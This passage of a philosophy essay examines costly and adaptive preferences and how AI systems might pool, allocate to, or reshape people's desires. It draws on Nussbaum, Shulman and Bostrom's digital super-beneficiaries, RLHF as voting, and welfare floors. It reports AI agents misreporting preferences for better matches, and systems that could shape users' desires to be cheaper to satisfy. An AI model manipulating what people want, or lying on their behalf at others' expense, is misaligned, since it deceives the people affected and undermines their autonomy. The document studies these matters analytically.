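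The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to do without such a list. He proposed counting only the desires that would survive repeated reflection on the facts, free from pressure by people in authority. One of his examples is a wealthy man who grew up poor during the Depression and still buys second-hand clothes and eats stale bread, which makes his family unhappy. Brandt thinks early poverty exaggerated the man's desire to save, and that reflection would weaken it. Nussbaum asks how anyone can call the desire exaggerated without a view about how much saving is reasonable.

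Brandt's method would still help where low expectations come from missing information, as they partly did in Andhra Pradesh. It may do less for Jayamma, a brick-kiln worker whom Nussbaum describes. She knew that women did heavier work for less pay, but didn't complain because she thought the arrangement would never change.

### Overriding what people want

Critics often call feminists who challenge such preferences undemocratic, asking what gives them the right to tell other women what to want. Nussbaum takes this objection seriously. She thinks desires matter because people are active, striving beings. Her main answer is that governments should give people the ability to live in certain ways and let them decide whether to use it. She adds that tradition and intimidation can make people content with few freedoms, so deferring to their contentment may serve democracy badly.

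The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's approach shows people one kind of respect but not another. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018), she adds that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone when judged from one point in her life and good when judged from another. Suppose a woman grew up expecting only a domestic life. At 18 she might have done better with wider ambitions, but at 50 she may have good reason to value the life she has made, and may lose a great deal if someone persuades her that it was a mistake.

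Offering people more is less disrespectful than overriding their choices, but a planner who builds a well that a village hasn't asked for spends money that could have bought something people did ask for. The case for the well is still strong because people need clean water whatever else they want. It would be much harder to justify an opera house by arguing that the villagers would want one if they had grown up differently.

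### Making desires cheaper

Cohen notes that people can satisfy more of their preferences by cultivating ones that are easier to satisfy. A system that serves people could cultivate such preferences in them. Since satisfaction is *x*/*c*, halving *c* raises it as much as doubling *x*, and may not use any extra resources. Even expensive persuasion can raise satisfaction. Someone with £100 and a *c* of 4 has a satisfaction of 25. If a planner spends £40 of that money on lowering the person's *c* to 1, the remaining £60 gives a satisfaction of 60. By this measure, the change is worth making at any price below £75.

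The rule a planner follows determines whose desires she gains most by changing. Under the sum rule, she gains most by changing the desires of whoever already has the cheapest ones, because that person gets all the money. Under the product rule, halving anyone's *c* doubles the product, so it makes no difference whom she chooses. Under the worst-off-first rule, she gains most by changing the desires of the person with the costliest ones, because that person's needs hold down everyone's satisfaction. So the planner who is most generous to people with costly desires also gains the most by getting rid of those desires.

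This isn't always sinister, since a man who hates tap water may be glad to lose the aversion. But Elster argues that if preferences adapt without limit, people will be satisfied whatever the planner does, so aiming to satisfy them gives her no guidance. The planner needs some other standard for judging which changes are acceptable.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose such a standard for AI systems. They object that most alignment research treats people's preferences as fixed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a similar objection, and add that it is unclear what aligning a system with someone means once that person's preferences change. Kanwal and Tran model preferences as several layers, from short-term wants and practical goals to identity and values, all of which can change as a person uses an AI system. They want designers to limit the system's influence so that people's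 values stay coherent and well informed, and people would endorse them on reflection. A system would fail this test if it kept someone ignorant so that he would be content with less, but it might pass if it introduced him to cheaper food that he came to prefer.

The proposal is a theory of how AI influence should work and doesn't measure how much influence there is. The observed effects that Kanwal and Tran cite are more limited. Psychologists have found that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand, but that research isn't about AI. In a network experiment, software agents that encouraged particular pairs of participants to cooperate raised cooperation overall, but this change in behavior may not reflect a change in preferences.

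Kanwal and Tran also mention casual listeners whom YouTube's recommendations turn into obsessed fans, and people who come to depend on chatbots for emotional support. These people end up wanting more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many designers of recommendation systems assume that the items people engage with most are the ones they find most rewarding. On that assumption, a system does well if a user develops an appetite for endless videos. The company can satisfy this appetite cheaply, but the user loses his evenings to it. The evidence that AI systems influence what people want is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make people content with less.

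### Minds with inexpensive preferences

A developer could also create new minds whose desires take few resources to satisfy. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss machines that could reason, have desires and perhaps have conscious experiences. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources, partly because they find "utility monster" offensive.

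A digital mind could become a super-beneficiary by having preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as that someone press a particular red button at least once, or that at least fourteen stars exist. Some theories of well-being exclude pointless preferences or count only those a person endorses. Shulman and Bostrom think designers could meet these conditions by creating minds that want something like love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfying those wants in virtual reality.

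Digital minds might also need few resources to run, think much faster than humans and copy themselves easily. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of life instead of one. All humans would have costly desires compared with such minds.

Rescaling everyone's preferences to a scale from 0 to 1 deals with a single utility monster, but it would not help against many minds that can each reach 1 with almost no resources.

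A single mind with preferences that are easy to satisfy may be no threat, though. If it only wants there to be at least fourteen stars, it is already satisfied and needs no more resources. Suppose a planner has £1 million to divide between 100 humans, who each need £10,000 to be completely satisfied, and some digital minds, which each need £1. Each individual's satisfaction rises steadily with the money they receive until they have the amount they need, and then stops rising.

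| Rule | Each human gets, with 1,000 minds | Each human gets, with 1 million minds |
|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | £9,990 | £0 |
| Product rule | £9,990 | £1 |
| Equal satisfaction | £9,990 | £5,000 |
| Equal shares | £909 | £1 |

With 1,000 minds, humans lose almost nothing unless the planner gives everyone an equal share, even though the minds couldn't use most of theirs. With a million minds, humans keep much only if the planner makes everyone equally satisfied. People who object to paying for Louis's claret might welcome that rule here, because it gives the most to whoever has the costliest desires.

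The difference between the columns supports a criticism in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum. Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals, but they include rapid reproduction among the ways to create them. A large enough group can outweigh humanity even if no member is more efficient than a human. A limit on numbers would therefore solve the problem in the table, but not the problem of a single mind that never stops gaining from extra resources.

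### What humans would keep

One way to avoid the conflict is not to create such minds. Some philosophers hold that morality requires us to make people happy but not to create more happy people, so nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of this view also implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. The view also doesn't resolve the conflict once the minds exist. If a government then paid everyone an equal basic income, rapid copying of digital minds could push the payment below what a human needs to live.

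Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. For a utilitarian, this would be almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom think humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world enormously richer. That depends heavily on the size of the increase. Humans would have as much as they have now if total resources grew ten-thousandfold, 100 times as much if they grew a millionfold, and only 1 per cent as much if they grew a hundredfold.

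Keeping to the bargain would be hard once the minds outnumbered humans. Shulman and Bostrom think limits on reproduction could be fair, because humans would probably accept them too if people could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste. Parents might have to deposit enough money to support their children, and anyone who copied himself might have to share his vote with the copies. Such rules would be consistent with the principle that two minds with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence.

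Developers could also design digital minds to support human privileges. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that this may be objectionable, as it would be to engineer a child's values before birth. But they point out that parents can leave a child's genes alone, whereas programmers have to choose some preferences. They also think the guilt and inner conflict that such engineering could cause in a human might be avoidable in digital minds. Avoiding them would address the worry that the minds might suffer, but not that they might get too little. Nussbaum quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that men want in a wife "not a forced slave but a willing one", and that they use education to produce her. If a developer designs a mind never to complain, its contentment is even weaker evidence of fair treatment than the Calcutta widows' answers were.

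All this assumes that digital minds can have welfare. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, and note that some accounts of moral status don't require consciousness. A machine can have preferences in the thin sense that they help to explain its behaviour, but if welfare requires experience, pressing the red button may not benefit the machine. Shulman and Bostrom also object to methods that would give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind. Anyone using a preference-satisfaction objective therefore has to decide whose preferences count before adding them up.

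Doubt about machine welfare would not by itself protect humans under the sum rule. In the example, a pound produces 10,000 times as much satisfaction for a digital mind as for a human. If the planner thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the minds have welfare, a pound spent on them still has 100 times the expected benefit. To favour humans, she would have to be more than 99.99 per cent sure that the minds have no welfare.

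## How an AI that pools many people's preferences could treat costly ones

AI systems already serve groups of people from one budget. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) mentions a student who accidentally used up the tokens meant for an entire course. A system that divides a budget on purpose needs a rule, and the rules discussed so far would divide it very differently among the same three people.

Suppose a council gives an AI system £90 a month to spend on outings for Ana, Ben and Cleo. Ana likes swimming, and each pound spent on her adds one unit of satisfaction. Ben liked swimming too, but he chose to develop a taste for opera, knowing what tickets cost, and now needs £4 per unit. Cleo likes swimming as much as Ana does, but she also needs £4 per unit because her disability means she needs adapted transport and a helper.

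| Rule | Ana, Ben and Cleo get | Their satisfactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | £90, £0, £0 | 90, 0, 0 | 90 |
| Equal shares | £30, £30, £30 | 30, 7.5, 7.5 | 45 |
| Equal satisfaction | £10, £40, £40 | 10, 10, 10 | 30 |
| Responsibility rule (equal satisfaction, but treating Ben's cost as £1) | £15, £15, £60 | 15, 3.75, 15 | 33.75 |
| Guaranteed minimum (5 units each, then the sum rule) | £50, £20, £20 | 50, 5, 5 | 60 |

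Under the sum rule, Ben and Cleo get less money than Ana and are less satisfied. Both have a good complaint, since even people who refuse to subsidize Ben's opera usually think he should keep an ordinary share. Under equal shares, which the product rule also selects here, only Cleo has a strong complaint, because a disability she didn't choose leaves her a quarter as satisfied as Ana.

Under equal satisfaction, Ana has a complaint against Ben. All three would have reached 15 units if he had kept to swimming, but his new taste lowers each person's satisfaction by 5. The responsibility rule puts Ana and Cleo back at 15 and leaves Ben with the whole loss. He can reply that he is now the least satisfied of the three and still gives up half of an equal share to help pay for Cleo's transport. The strength of his reply depends on whether people should bear the cost of tastes they chose.

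The guaranteed minimum is a compromise between the sum rule and equal satisfaction. Each extra unit guaranteed to everyone takes 8 units from Ana, and at a guarantee of 10 all three are equally satisfied. Cleo can object that a guarantee of 5 is arbitrary and that the system treats her disability exactly like Ben's opera. Of the five rules, only the responsibility rule distinguishes Ben from Cleo, and it relies on a fact about Ben's past that his preferences don't contain.

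### What the system has to know

Equal shares require the least information, though a system that buys the outings itself must know what each person likes. The other four rules also require a scale for comparing people's satisfaction and an estimate of what each unit of satisfaction costs. The responsibility rule requires the history of each taste as well.

People's behaviour is an unreliable guide to their preferences. The Stanford University textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes a hypothetical smart pantry that records someone eating Doritos whenever they are available and infers that he prefers them, when he may only be giving in to habit. If Cleo rarely goes out because transport is difficult, a leisure system could make the opposite mistake and infer that she doesn't much want to.

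The history of a taste is even harder to establish if the system helped shape it in the way Kanwal and Tran describe. If the system spent a year recommending opera to Ben, his taste is less clearly his own doing, and the system's operator would be a poor judge of how much he should pay for it.

The system could ask people what they want, but they could gain from some kind of lie under most of the rules. The table shows what Ben could gain by lying if Ana and Cleo told the truth.

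| Rule | A profitable lie for Ben | His satisfaction if honest | If he lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | His cost is only 90p | 0 | 22.5 |
| Equal shares | None | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Equal satisfaction | His cost is £8 | 10 | 13.8 |
| Responsibility rule | He couldn't help acquiring the taste | 3.75 | 10 |
| Guaranteed minimum | His cost is only 90p | 5 | 16.3 |

Under the guaranteed minimum, Ben could also gain by claiming a cost of £8, which would double his satisfaction to 10, so the rule rewards him for seeming either easier or harder to please than he is.

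Equal shares prevent people from gaining by lying only when the system hands out money. Suppose it uses the product rule to divide six opera tickets and six swimming passes between Ana and Ben. Ben wants only opera, and Ana has come to like both equally. If she is honest, she gets the six passes and he gets the six tickets. If she claims to like opera three times as much as swimming, she also gets two of his tickets. The product rule protects against exaggeration, but not against lies about which things a person prefers.

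AI agents may soon tell such lies on people's behalf. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), AI agents submitted preferences under several matching rules. Under the Boston mechanism, which is manipulable, some agents misreported their preferences and got better matches at other agents' expense. Under another manipulable rule, agents who misreported often got worse results themselves.

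### Making honesty pay

Exaggerated need is a familiar problem in relief work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the charity GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment in three weeks, and it allocated supplies by what health facilities said they needed. Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026), in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, describe this case and study a planner who visits people one after another and cannot check how much each one needs. A person's fill rate is the amount they receive divided by the amount they need, and the planner wants to keep the lowest fill rate high.

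A cap is one rule that gives people no reason to lie about their needs. The planner gives people what they ask for up to a fixed limit, so those who need less get exactly what they need, and those who need more get the limit and gain nothing by exaggerating. Salamat and colleagues prove that, with two people to serve, a cap is the best such rule for the first if receiving too much does little harm. When it does more harm, offering only certain amounts can work better. In their simulations, ignoring dishonesty could lead to much greater losses than designing a rule to prevent it, especially when supplies were neither plentiful nor very scarce.

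All this assumes that people don't want more than they need, which is more often true of masks than of money. A cap also places the shortage on people with costly needs. Suppose Ana needs £10 to get 10 units, Ben and Cleo need £40 each to get the same, and the planner has only £50. A cap of £20 per person meets all of Ana's need and half of Ben's and Cleo's. Funding the same share of each person's need would meet 56 per cent of it, but only if the planner already knew the true figures.

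Lotteries can help too. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026) finds that, in large public programmes with scarce resources, choosing at random among middle-ranking applicants gives the best balance between matching resources to people and overall welfare. Where people can pay, the planner can charge each person for the burden they place on others. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies such a scheme to people who find it easier to compare options than to state their exact costs. These payments encourage honesty in order to support the sum rule, so they would not help Cleo.

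### Training as a vote

Developers face a related problem when they decide how one model should behave towards everyone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a reward model to predict these choices, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

If people disagree, developers who pool their preferences are in effect holding an election. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that under ideal conditions the standard method ranks answers by their Borda scores, where an answer's score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. This favours answers that most people find acceptable, and critics of the Borda rule have long complained that it rewards blandness.

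Borda scores also don't measure how much anybody cares. Suppose 90 people would gain one unit each from answers with tables. Ten blind people use screen readers that handle tables badly, and would gain 20 units each from plain text. Plain text adds 200 units and tables add 90, so the sum rule selects plain text. But if everyone answers consistently, tables win 90 per cent of the comparisons. If the blind users gained only five units each, tables would win by the same margin, and the sum rule would select tables too. We therefore can't tell from the votes whether a minority's desire is costly to satisfy or merely outnumbered.

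Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose their voting rule openly, drawing on existing results in social choice theory. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known counting methods each produce a different winner from the same ballots. One of the paper's proposals is to have a jury rank the answers to each prompt, then combine the rankings by an explicit rule before training the reward model. Developers could also train a model of individual preferences, use it to simulate ratings from a representative population, and combine those ratings.

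The theory also helps identify incentives to exaggerate. Suppose one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others think it deserves 6. The average is 5, but the first rater can pull it down to 4 by saying 0. If the developers use the median instead, the result is 6 whatever he says. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the median gives him no reason to lie if he only wants the result to be close to his true rating. But the median ignores sincere strong objections as well as exaggerated ones. If Ana and Ben rate a plan at 6 and Cleo gives it 0 because it leaves her at home, the median is still 6.

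Developers who fit a single reward model have chosen a rule for pooling preferences, whether or not they realize it, so there is a strong case for choosing one openly. But a better voting rule wouldn't necessarily treat costly desires fairly, because a ranking doesn't show what each desire costs to satisfy or how strongly a person holds it. Applying the sum rule or equal satisfaction requires more information than rankings provide. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are developing methods that optimize for the worst result or for other nonlinear combinations of scores, much as a planner does by raising inequality aversion (ρ). These methods require scores that are comparable between people.

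### Maximizing the total above a floor

Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) apply something like the guaranteed minimum to AI training in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They estimate each person's preferences from that person's choices, and measure how much better or worse a model's decisions are for that person than random decisions would be. They then look for the model behaviour that gives the greatest total welfare while keeping every individual, or every group, above a chosen floor.

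They prove that the solution also maximizes a weighted total that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. In the outings example, each unit of Ben's and Cleo's satisfaction would count four times. But every division of the £90 would then have the same weighted total, because the extra weight cancels the extra cost. The system would still need the floor to choose £50, £20 and £20.

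Wojtowicz and colleagues used data on kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and answers from language models. For the language model answers, they estimated the preferences of 2,387 people. Both maximizing total welfare and RLHF left some of these people worse off than random decisions would have. Welfare floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people who, in effect, had costly desires, because their preferences conflicted with nearly everyone else's.

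The kidney and food data are less relevant to costly desires than they seem, because they record people's opinions about who should get a kidney or a food donation. In the food dataset, 19 people connected with a food charity each made 45 choices between possible recipients. A floor would protect these respondents from having their views overruled too often, but it would not guarantee any patient a kidney or any family a meal. People in both datasets mostly agreed on which considerations counted for or against a recipient but differed on how much each mattered.

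Wojtowicz and colleagues also discuss limiting the harm that one person's participation does to everybody else. This has the opposite effect from a floor, because it reduces the weight of people whose preferences make others worse off, and they are often the same people a floor protects. Without a floor, Cleo gets nothing, but with one, she and Ben together leave Ana 40 units worse off. Someone who wants to limit harm has to decide whether Cleo is suffering it or causing it, because the mathematics is compatible with either answer.

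Another of their constraints requires people to accept a personal loss if the average gain is large enough. This can be hard on people with costly desires. Suppose the outings budget starts from equal shares and everyone counts their own satisfaction twice as heavily as the average. Giving all the money to Ana lowers Ben's and Cleo's satisfaction by 7.5 units each and raises the average by 15. The constraint allows this because the average gain is twice what Ben and Cleo each lose.

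If honesty matters most, the system can pick a person at random and do what that person wants. Nobody gains by lying, and under certain conditions a single model can reproduce the average result of this lottery. In the outings example, the lottery gives each person a one-in-three chance of the whole £90, so on average they are exactly as satisfied as under equal shares. The lottery does worst when a few people care intensely about something and most others lean slightly the other way, as in the screen reader example. RLHF has the same weakness when people answer consistently. If people with weak preferences answer less consistently, the answers reveal something about how strong preferences are, but Wojtowicz and colleagues show that people can then gain by exaggerating.

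### Whose preferences to collect

Learning what people want also costs money. Developers can save some of it by having an AI model guess people's choices, but the model guesses less accurately for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study how to allocate a limited number of human labels, each recording one person's real choice between two answers. Their method estimates how much error each label would remove, then gives priority to people the model represents badly and, if the developer wishes, to a designated group.

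When the model predicts a person's preferences poorly, representing that person as well as others takes more labels. But each label may also reduce the error more, because there is more error to remove. The sum rule can therefore favour such a person, as it favours a kidney patient whose treatment is affordable.

The exception is someone for whom the model makes many small errors. Suppose the model predicts ten choices for each of two people. It is off by 0.2 on each of the first person's choices. For the second person, it is off by 0.5 on two choices and exactly right on the rest. With only two labels available, the sum rule corrects the second person's two large errors, although the first person's average error is twice as high. Ding and colleagues prove more generally that maximizing average accuracy can leave a group below an acceptable standard even when the budget could have met every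 group's standard.

In the experiments, the sum rule helped the people whom the model represented worst. With real labels for 20 per cent of choices, it raised the accuracy score of the lowest-scoring tenth by 4.8 to 5.7 percentage points more than random selection did. Raising ρ from 0 to 6 added at most 0.3 points. Giving double weight to a designated tenth of people had a much larger effect. Under the sum rule, that group's score rose by 9 to 10 points and it received more than a third of the labels, while the average and the lowest scores fell.

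These differences nearly disappeared once Ding and colleagues trained a model on the labels. In the two regions where they compared four settings, changing the weights and ρ moved each accuracy measure by no more than 0.13 points for people in the training data. Their method beat random selection by at least 0.37 points. In this test, finding informative labels therefore mattered more than the exact rule for sharing them out. But the preferences were synthetic, so the test shows how well a model learns to predict simulated people.

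### Standards that people could agree on

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think aggregated preferences are the wrong target for AI. Comparing one person's satisfaction with another's needs a moral justification, which utility theory doesn't supply. Working out what would best satisfy everybody is computationally intractable, and the companies and governments that could build an impartial planner have little incentive to do so. They propose that each AI system follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects could negotiate and accept. A self-driving car, for example, would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user without harming others.

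They add that much existing training already works this way. People who label answers as helpful or harmless are applying a standard, not necessarily saying what they would like for themselves. Standards can also protect people whom a majority would outvote. Most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the copyright owners could reasonably insist on a veto.

An AI's role can settle some questions about costly desires without comparing people's satisfactions. If the council's system exists to make local leisure accessible, then getting Cleo to the pool is part of its job, and buying Ben's opera tickets may not be. This is an advantage over pooling preferences, but it depends on someone having already decided what the system is for. If its role is to support the arts, Ben's claim looks much stronger. A role also doesn't determine how much to spend, since giving Cleo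 £20, £40 or £60 would each be consistent with making leisure accessible.

The negotiators would have to settle that figure, and the result would depend on how they bargained. A standard theory, also due to Nash, predicts the division that maximizes the product of people's gains over what they would have without an agreement. If all three would otherwise have nothing, they agree on £30 each, and Cleo's higher cost makes no difference. If Ana could secure £30 by herself, she gets that plus a third of the remaining £60, so the division is £50, £20 and £20. The guaranteed minimum gives the same division, but here it results from Ana's stronger bargaining position, not from protecting Ben and Cleo.

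Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are aware of this danger. They say that mutual benefit is not enough and that no stakeholder should be able to reasonably reject the standards. Cleo could then reject equal shares by arguing that her disability shouldn't keep her at home, and Ana could reject paying for a taste that Ben chose. But to decide whether these objections are reasonable, the negotiators have to answer the questions that divide Cohen, Dworkin and Scanlon. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems approximate what ideal negotiators would agree on. It assumes that the aim is mutual benefit, measured by preferences or welfare and "perhaps aggregated in some nonstandard way". On that version, the negotiators still have to choose between the sum rule and its rivals.

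Negotiators can consider that Cleo is disabled and that Ben chose opera, facts that a preference-satisfaction objective leaves out. They may also find it easier to agree on a minimum standard of access than on a scale for comparing swimming with opera. But people with costly desires are usually a minority, and they can lose a negotiation as easily as a vote. *Position* (2026) warns that an AI that faithfully represents every group's typical views presents their prejudices as options instead of removing them.

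Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people who can't agree could often run separate AI systems, with little loss when the systems don't affect anyone else. Ana, Ben and Cleo would then split the £90 and spend their shares separately. If the shares were equal, Cleo would be back at 7.5 units, and Ana would have no further reason to discuss her transport.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats alignment as a continuing question of governance about whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what sacrifice. He wants institutions that let the people affected by a system contest its objectives after it is in use. This matters particularly for costly desires, because costs change. If adapted transport became as cheap as an ordinary bus, Cleo would need £10 instead of £40 to reach 10 units, and a standard the three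 had negotiated at the old price would give her more than anyone had intended.
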